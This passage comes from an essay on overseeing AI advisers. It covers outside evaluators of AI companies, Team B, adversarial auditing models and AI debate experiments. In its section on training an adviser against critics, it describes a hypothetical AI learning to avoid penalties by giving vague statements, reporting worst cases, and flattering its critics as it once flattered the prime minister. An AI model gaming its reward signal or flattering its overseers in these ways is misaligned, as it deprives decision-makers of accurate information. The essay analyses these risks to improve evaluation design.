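At both companies, management chooses the evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation, and that the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that an AI company's embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with it. Accenture does not appear to meet that standard. Its findings may still be unbiased, but Gujarat's experience is a good reason to avoid the arrangement.

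Anthropic has discussed pilots in which nonprofit evaluators would use their own money. A company could not then use fees to pressure evaluators, but it could still use access, which they need even more. After a harsh report, it could decline to renew an evaluator's access and invite a more lenient one. Gujarat's experiment prevented this because a factory could not dismiss its assigned auditor. Self-funding also restricts the work to evaluators with generous donors, and CNBC quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asking who will pay for it.

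Illinois will require audits from 2028. A legal requirement makes it harder for a company to stop the audits when they become embarrassing, but it doesn't ensure that they are honest. Gujarat's audits had been compulsory for more than a decade when the rechecks found that most of the supposedly clean factories were over the dust limit.

### Why the companies limit access

Anthropic says it keeps some safety information secret because it could help malicious actors, and other details, such as how much computing power it uses or how it trains its models, because they are commercially sensitive. It presents outside evaluators as a solution, since they can study the secret material and publish their conclusions. But even METR may not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models.

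These limits are harder to accept because trade secrets may bear on safety. Reuters cites a person familiar with earlier negotiations who said the information companies guard most closely can also be relevant to judging a model's risks. Reuters had reported earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators published, though Anthropic became more flexible as its talks went on.

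Under the final terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction without revealing what the company removed. Evaluations of the prime minister's adviser could follow the same rule. If the prime minister's office deletes a paragraph about the foreign investor from an evaluator's report, the evaluator could announce that the missing paragraph affects the conclusion. Parliament would then know where to ask questions, and the investor's offer would stay secret.

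Evaluators also learn from employees, who may be afraid to talk. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three people that autumn for violating its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with outside evaluators. Either way, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking freely. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would help only if the company couldn't find out who said what.

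### Testing claims, and testing the testers

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organizing evaluations around the company's own claims. The company states why it believes a model is safe, evaluators try to confirm or refute this, and the public sees the result. Apollo adds that evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Similarly, in Gujarat, the factories that cleaned up were the ones that faced serious penalties.

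The developer of the prime minister's adviser might claim that it reports bad news equally often whether the railway belongs to the prime minister or to the opposition. An evaluator could test this with the paired forecasts described for the Community Writer. A specific claim leaves less room for a vague, friendly verdict. But the developer could choose a claim that is easy to satisfy, so evaluators should be able to add their own.

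None of the 2026 arrangements described here uses random assignment. AI companies could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could randomly assign each company an evaluator from a list of qualified organizations. Learning to evaluate a large AI company takes much longer than learning to measure dust in a chimney. When auditing takes long to learn, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year so that they can use what they have learned about the client. A fixed term of, say, three years would also protect an evaluator who published a harsh report in the first year.

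Few organizations would qualify. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A random draw among four or five groups that all want to stay on good terms with the same companies would offer much less protection than a draw among Gujarat's dozens of audit firms. Rechecks would therefore be more important, and they should be easier than for a railway forecast. A company can store the exact version of a model that an evaluator tested, so a second evaluator can repeat the tests months later. If the developer of the prime minister's adviser kept every version and the files it had read, a rechecker could ask an old version for the railway briefing repeatedly and count how often it left out the fares.

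## Team B and the use of opponents as evaluators

A rechecker on a fixed fee can test the claims in a briefing, but has little reason to search the transport ministry's files for a fact that nobody has mentioned. Declared opponents of the railway have much more reason to look, so the developer might let them read the files and criticize the prime minister's briefings.

In 1976, outside critics of the United States' estimates of Soviet nuclear forces received the CIA's secret evidence and wrote a rival assessment. The exercise became known as Team B, and people have argued ever since about whether it corrected a bias in the estimates or introduced the bias of those who selected the critics.

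### Who chose the critics

Every year, the CIA and other agencies wrote a National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet forces for nuclear war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed these estimates understated Soviet progress. In August 1975, its chairman proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Gerald Ford. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) recounts that William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put the board off by suggesting that it first examine that year's estimate. An internal CIA memo warned that a group doing such an analysis would be hard to accommodate "without prostituting the whole intelligence process".

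The board examined the estimate, found it weak and asked again in April 1976. Colby's successor, the future president George Bush, agreed. Under the rules Cherne set out in *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*, three B Teams would each study one disputed subject, with access to all the information that the regular analysts, or A Team, had. The two sides would exchange drafts and defend them face to face, without trying to reach a compromise. Selected readers would then receive the B Teams' papers along with the official estimate.

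The rules on access were fair, but the selection of critics was less fair. Bush was to choose them in consultation with the board's evaluation committee, which had already judged the estimates deficient. The Senate committee found that board members took an active role in the selection. Two panels dealt with technical subjects, missile accuracy and low-altitude air defense. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the third, on Soviet objectives. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), states that the panel's members were "deliberately selected" from analysts known to take a more somber view of the Soviet threat.

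The panel's task was also one-sided. The panel had to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the estimates suggested, and nobody asked a panel whether a good case could be made that they were less threatening. A capable group will nearly always find a good case for what its sponsor asks it to argue.

The minutes, *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (CIA, 1976), record that the members agreed to write a "lawyer's brief". They considered asking three outsiders to criticize their draft, two of whom, Edward Teller and John Foster, sat on the board's evaluation committee. Pipes, the panel's leader, also discussed the report's purpose with that committee's chairman, Robert Galvin, who approved of it. The same few people had therefore criticized the estimates, helped choose the new critics and discussed the report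 with Pipes while he was preparing it.

The panel's members still disagreed on some points. Daniel Graham, a retired general, said the Soviets were building forces to fight a war and gained deterrence as a side benefit. John Vogt, another retired general, replied that the Soviets would rather avoid war and wanted forces strong enough to make the United States hesitate.

### What the panel claimed and how it fared

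The panel mainly criticized the analysts for "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. Satellite photographs of missiles didn't show what Soviet leaders intended, so the analysts had relied on American ideas. Because Americans saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, the analysts assumed that the Soviets built missiles mainly to deter it. The panel concluded from Soviet military writings, shelters and hardened command posts that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It warned that the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983.

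The panel could point to real mistakes. In the 1964 estimate, analysts saw no reason to believe that the Soviet Union wanted to match the American number of intercontinental missiles, but by 1968 they expected it to overtake the United States shortly. In May 1976, the CIA doubled its estimate of Soviet defense spending. The panel treated this as evidence that the Soviet Union put its military before everything else. But according to the Office of the Historian's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*, Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, told Ford that the United States had underestimated Soviet effort and overestimated Soviet efficiency, which made no difference to the strength of Soviet forces.

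Later evidence mostly contradicts the panel's central claim. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used Soviet archival documents to show that Soviet missiles could not have carried out a successful first strike. He also found strong indications that the Soviet Union had never tried to build missiles that could. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that, by the late 1960s, the Soviets accepted that nuclear forces had a deterrent role. Nearly all the officials interviewed had believed that the United States was preparing a first strike. Former officials may have wanted to make their country look defensive, but Podvig's evidence about the missiles does not depend on their memories.

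The panel also expected the Soviet Union to build perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than it would need for targets near its borders. The journalist Fareed Zakaria later put the actual number at 235. Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* (CIA) reports that the Soviets deployed the Backfire for missions in neighboring regions, as the CIA had predicted. Garthoff blames the mistake on an American habit of judging Soviet weapons by the intercontinental balance. The panel itself engaged in a kind of mirror-imaging when it supported its view by pointing out that the United States classed its own shorter-range FB-111 as a strategic bomber.

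The Senate committee considered the technical panels the most rewarding part of the exercise because both sides listened to each other, but a courteous exchange between experts doesn't guarantee a more accurate result. The missile panel believed that Soviet guidance was better than the estimates assumed, although it had no data on the guidance of two of the newest missiles. Podvig found that American estimates substantially overstated Soviet accuracy, so the panel was probably pushing them in the wrong direction.

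In a verdict quoted in *Team B*, an encyclopedia article, Garthoff concluded that virtually all of the panel's criticisms had proved wrong.

### How defenders answer

The Senate committee concluded that the makeup of the objectives panel had "predetermined" the outcome, and recommended that future panels represent a broad range of views. It did not judge which side was right. Two of its members objected. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that the exercise was supposed to find out why the estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to pick people who disagreed with them. He wrote that a similar panel in 1962 might have consisted of skeptics about the "missile gap", the mistaken belief that the Soviets were ahead in missiles. Senator Malcolm Wallop added that nobody can assess the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate.

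Both objections have force. A fully representative panel might repeat the compromise it was meant to test. However, Moynihan also proposed judging each argument by how well it predicted and explained events. In 1978 he thought the estimates had failed by that standard and the panel's approach promised better. On the evidence now available, the panel does badly by the same standard.

The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends the panel more narrowly, arguing that some of the analytical pitfalls the panel identified still affect American assessments of adversaries. This could be true even if the panel's forecasts were poor. Some of the panel's advice was also sensible, such as its proposal that major estimates include a review of how earlier ones had turned out.

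The panel seems to have exposed a real weakness in the analysts' method, then supplied the views its members had been chosen for. Its timing may have made this worse. At a joint meeting of the B Teams, one participant said that underestimates and overestimates came in cycles. The panel itself acknowledged that the estimates of 1973 to 1975 described the missile buildup more accurately than earlier ones, so it was partly correcting for errors that the analysts had already begun to fix. A developer who recruits opponents after a year of flattering briefings could make the same mistake if the adviser has already improved.

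### When each side reveals what the other hides

Economists have worked out when opponents are useful even though none is trustworthy alone. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, 1986) studies a decision-maker who depends on interested parties for facts. The parties can withhold facts but can't lie, because anyone can check the documents they produce.

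With only one party, the decision-maker has to be suspicious. Suppose a railway promoter knows what share of the cost fares will cover. A promoter whose figure is 80% will show it, because the decision-maker would take silence to mean a lower figure. Among those who stay silent, a promoter with 70% now has the best figure and so also gains by showing it. The same reasoning applies to each lower figure, until silence can mean only the worst one. This works if the decision-maker knows what the promoter knows and thinks through every step.

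This suspicion is unnecessary when there is a second party with opposed interests. Suppose the official who sets the railway's budget trusts every document that arrives. The promoter wants a large budget and the regional governments want a small one. The two relevant facts are the fares finding and a foreign investor's offer.

| Documents shown | Budget chosen | Who gains by showing the other facts |
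|---|---|---|
| Neither | £10 billion | Regional governments |
| Investor's offer only | £12 billion | Regional governments |
| Fares finding only | £5 billion | Promoter |
| Both | £7 billion | Nobody has anything left to show |

The regional governments have a reason to produce the fares finding if the budget is above £7 billion, and the promoter has a reason to produce the offer if it is below. The official therefore reaches the fully informed decision without having to be clever or suspicious. This works only if, for every other decision, at least one party prefers the fully informed decision and can prove the missing facts. If both parties want the railway, the fares finding can stay hidden.

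Team B met these conditions only in part. Both sides could examine a photograph of a missile silo, but neither could produce a document that settled what Soviet leaders intended. The theory therefore covers Soviet intentions, the objectives panel's main subject, least well.

The rules gave both sides equal access, but the sides did not have equal time or standing. The objectives panel had twelve weeks or less, and members of the air defense panel complained that they had too much data to evaluate. A party can fail to reveal a useful fact because nobody has had time to find it. The intelligence agencies, meanwhile, sent fairly junior specialists to argue with famous opponents.

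The two teams' interests were not truly opposed either. According to Senator Gary Hart, the Defense Department had more people on the A Team than the CIA or the State Department did. The A Team held a range of views and had no duty to argue that the threat was smaller than the estimates implied, so nobody was assigned to argue from evidence of Soviet weakness.

The theory also assumes that the parties don't coordinate and that the decision-maker sees what both produce. The panel and the A Team did not collude, but the panel worked closely with the board that had commissioned it. Details then leaked to the press, and the public read a one-sided version.

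### Experts who lean the same way

Claims about intentions are closer to those in *A Model of Expertise* (Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, 2001), which assumes that experts know the truth but can't prove it. Suppose fares might cover any share of the railway's cost from 0% to 100%, with every share equally likely. The prime minister knows that an expert always wants the estimate to be ten points too high. If the expert names an exact figure, the prime minister will correct for the bias, so the expert will exaggerate further.

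In the standard model that Krishna and Morgan built on, an expert who wants the estimate 10 points too high can credibly say only whether the figure is below or above 30%. The prime minister then assumes the middle of the reported range, 15% or 65%. If the true figure is 30%, the expert wants the prime minister to believe 40%, which is halfway between the two, so the boundary falls at 30%. If the true figure is 50%, the expert says "above 30%" and the prime minister believes 65%. An expert who wants the estimate 25 points too high can't credibly convey anything.

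Krishna and Morgan added a second expert, who speaks after the first. If both are biased in the same direction, the prime minister does no better than by consulting the less biased one alone. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both helps, and letting them rebut each other can get them to reveal everything they know. Krishna and Morgan assume that the prime minister knows each expert's bias.

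This raises doubts about how much the objectives panel could add. Air Force Intelligence had argued since 1960 that the Soviets were seeking decisive superiority, and Garthoff reports that its dissent appeared in most of the relevant estimates for thirty years, so Ford already had an adviser who leaned toward the panel's view. Wallop replied that the estimates had confined such dissents to little footnotes, so the panel may at least have made an old view harder to overlook. But its ten members were like-minded, so they provided fewer than ten independent opinions, as correlated raters do.

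### Paying for both sides of the argument

In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked why a court would hire two partisan lawyers when it could hire one neutral investigator. In their model, nobody can observe how hard an investigator works, so pay depends on the final decision.

Suppose an evaluator earns £1,000 whenever the evidence leads the developer to revise the railway briefing. The evaluator can search for signs that the briefing is too optimistic, signs that it is too pessimistic, or both. Each search succeeds with probability *p*, but if both succeed, the findings cancel out and the developer leaves the briefing unchanged.

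chance of a fee after one search = *p*

chance of a fee after two searches = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.5, both chances are 50%, so the second search earns the evaluator nothing. A neutral evaluator will do half the work and report a one-sided result. If the developer instead hires two advocates and pays each of them only when the briefing moves in that advocate's direction, each search has a 25% chance of earning £1,000. Both advocates will search as long as a search costs less than £250. Each will hide anything that hurts their own side, but their opponent will be looking for it.

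The objectives panel argued one side, and no team was assigned to argue the other. Its "lawyer's brief" was set against an estimate that several agencies had to issue jointly. Wallop called for competing teams, "each making the best possible case" from the evidence, which is close to Dewatripont and Tirole's design. In 1976, that would have required another team to argue that the estimates exaggerated the threat.

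The panel recommended repeating the exercise, perhaps every two years at first, with different members each time. Each team's report would go directly to the president and the secretaries of state and defense without revision. Changing the members would keep one faction from becoming permanent, but only if the same people didn't choose every team.

### A permanent devil's advocate

After failing to foresee the war of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence took a different approach and created a small department whose officers argue against the service's prevailing assessments. The department is nicknamed *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly that the opposite is more likely.

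This department still existed when Hamas attacked on October 7, 2023. According to Israeli press reports, its head had warned in the preceding weeks that Hamas might start a confrontation. Senior officers continued to believe that Hamas was deterred, so having a challenger was not enough to change the main assessment.

People expect a devil's advocate to disagree, so its objection alone reveals little about whether an assessment is wrong. Suppose that 10% of assessments are badly wrong, and that a devil's-advocate unit objects to 95% of those and 90% of the sound ones. An objection then raises the chance that an assessment is badly wrong from 10% to only 10.5%. If the unit objected to 80% of the wrong assessments and 20% of the sound ones, an objection would raise it to 31%. A unit that must always object can be useful only through the evidence it produces.

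The Israeli unit and Team B had nearly opposite weaknesses. A few officers inside a hierarchy, like those in the Israeli unit, can work for years with full access and still be easy to ignore. Team B had famous members and a powerful sponsor, so officials had to respond to it, but the sponsor also influenced what it looked for.

### Training an adviser against critics

Training creates a further problem because the adviser will adapt to its critics. Suppose the developer pays the opposition's research staff £1,000 for each fault they find in a briefing, and the adviser loses one point of reward for each fault. If the staff find fault with 30% of precise forecasts but only 5% of vague statements, such as "fares may fall short of expectations", the adviser loses less reward on average by being vague.

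With the training formula from the first section and β = 1, an adviser that began with precise forecasts in 70% of its drafts would use them in 66% after one round of training and in 22% after twelve monthly rounds. The adviser would have fewer confirmed faults, but the prime minister would learn less. A bonus of about 0.18 points for each precise forecast would cancel this effect, although somebody would have to decide which forecasts were precise enough.

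If critics are paid £1,000 for each complaint that an independent judge upholds and lose nothing when one is rejected, they will report everything that might conceivably be a fault. The developer could charge them for each rejected complaint. A £1,000 charge makes a complaint worthwhile only if it is more than 50% likely to succeed, and a £3,000 charge raises this to 75%. The higher charge would also discourage complaints about faults that are real but hard to prove.

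One-sided critics bias even an adviser that gives exact figures. Suppose the ministry's files support any figure from 40% to 60% for the fares' share of the cost, each equally likely. The adviser must report one number, and it loses reward in proportion to its error once the true figure is known.

| Critics' penalties | Figure that loses least on average |
|---|---|
| Equal for overstating and understating | 50% |
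| Three times as high for overstating | 45% |
| Only for overstating | 40% |

If critics punish only optimism, the adviser learns to report the worst case. Hart suspected that Team B's supporters wanted worst-case reports from the intelligence agencies. He accepted that worst-case analysis had some value but argued that a national estimate should give the director's best judgment of what was likely to happen. A developer could balance the penalties by also paying the railway's supporters to find excessive pessimism.

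An adviser may also learn to please its critics. If the opposition's staff find fewer faults in briefings that repeat their own arguments, the adviser will repeat them more often, flattering the opposition as it once flattered the prime minister. Paying critics from both sides and replacing them regularly would make this harder, but the judge who rules on complaints would become an obvious target for capture. The prime minister's office could also offer a critic more than £1,000 to overlook a fault, though with two opposed critics it might have to pay both.

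### Two AI advocates before one judge

The developer could give the advocates' work to AI systems, which would read the files faster than any research staff. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested whether opposed AI advocates help people who already have strong beliefs. Two AI systems argued opposite sides of factual claims about COVID-19 in front of human judges, some of whom held mainstream beliefs about the pandemic while others were skeptical. For comparison, people also judged claims with the help of a single AI adviser.

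Judges were about 10% more accurate with two opposed advocates than with one adviser. The gain was 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for the skeptics. In a later version of the study that also covered climate change, the overall gains ranged from 4% to 10%. When AI judges replaced the people, those given humanlike personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for AI judges without personas.

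The result is encouraging, but the gain was smaller among skeptics, and a prime minister who is convinced that the railway will pay for itself is probably more like the skeptics than the mainstream judges. The claims were also easier to check than a ten-year forecast. The experiment didn't train an adviser on the judges' decisions, so it can't show whether advocates would learn to exploit a judge's habits over time.

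In an earlier experiment, described in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two AI debaters read a story that the judge couldn't see. The debaters argued for different answers to a question about it, and a tool marked which of their quotations came from the text. AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without the story or the debate.

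The tool that marked quotations supplied the verifiable evidence on which Milgrom and Roberts's argument depends. The national archive could do the same in the railway case by confirming which of the advocates' quotations appear in its sealed copy of the ministry's files, but it could not confirm what those quotations imply about fares ten years from now. If both advocates were copies of one model, they would probably overlook the same documents.
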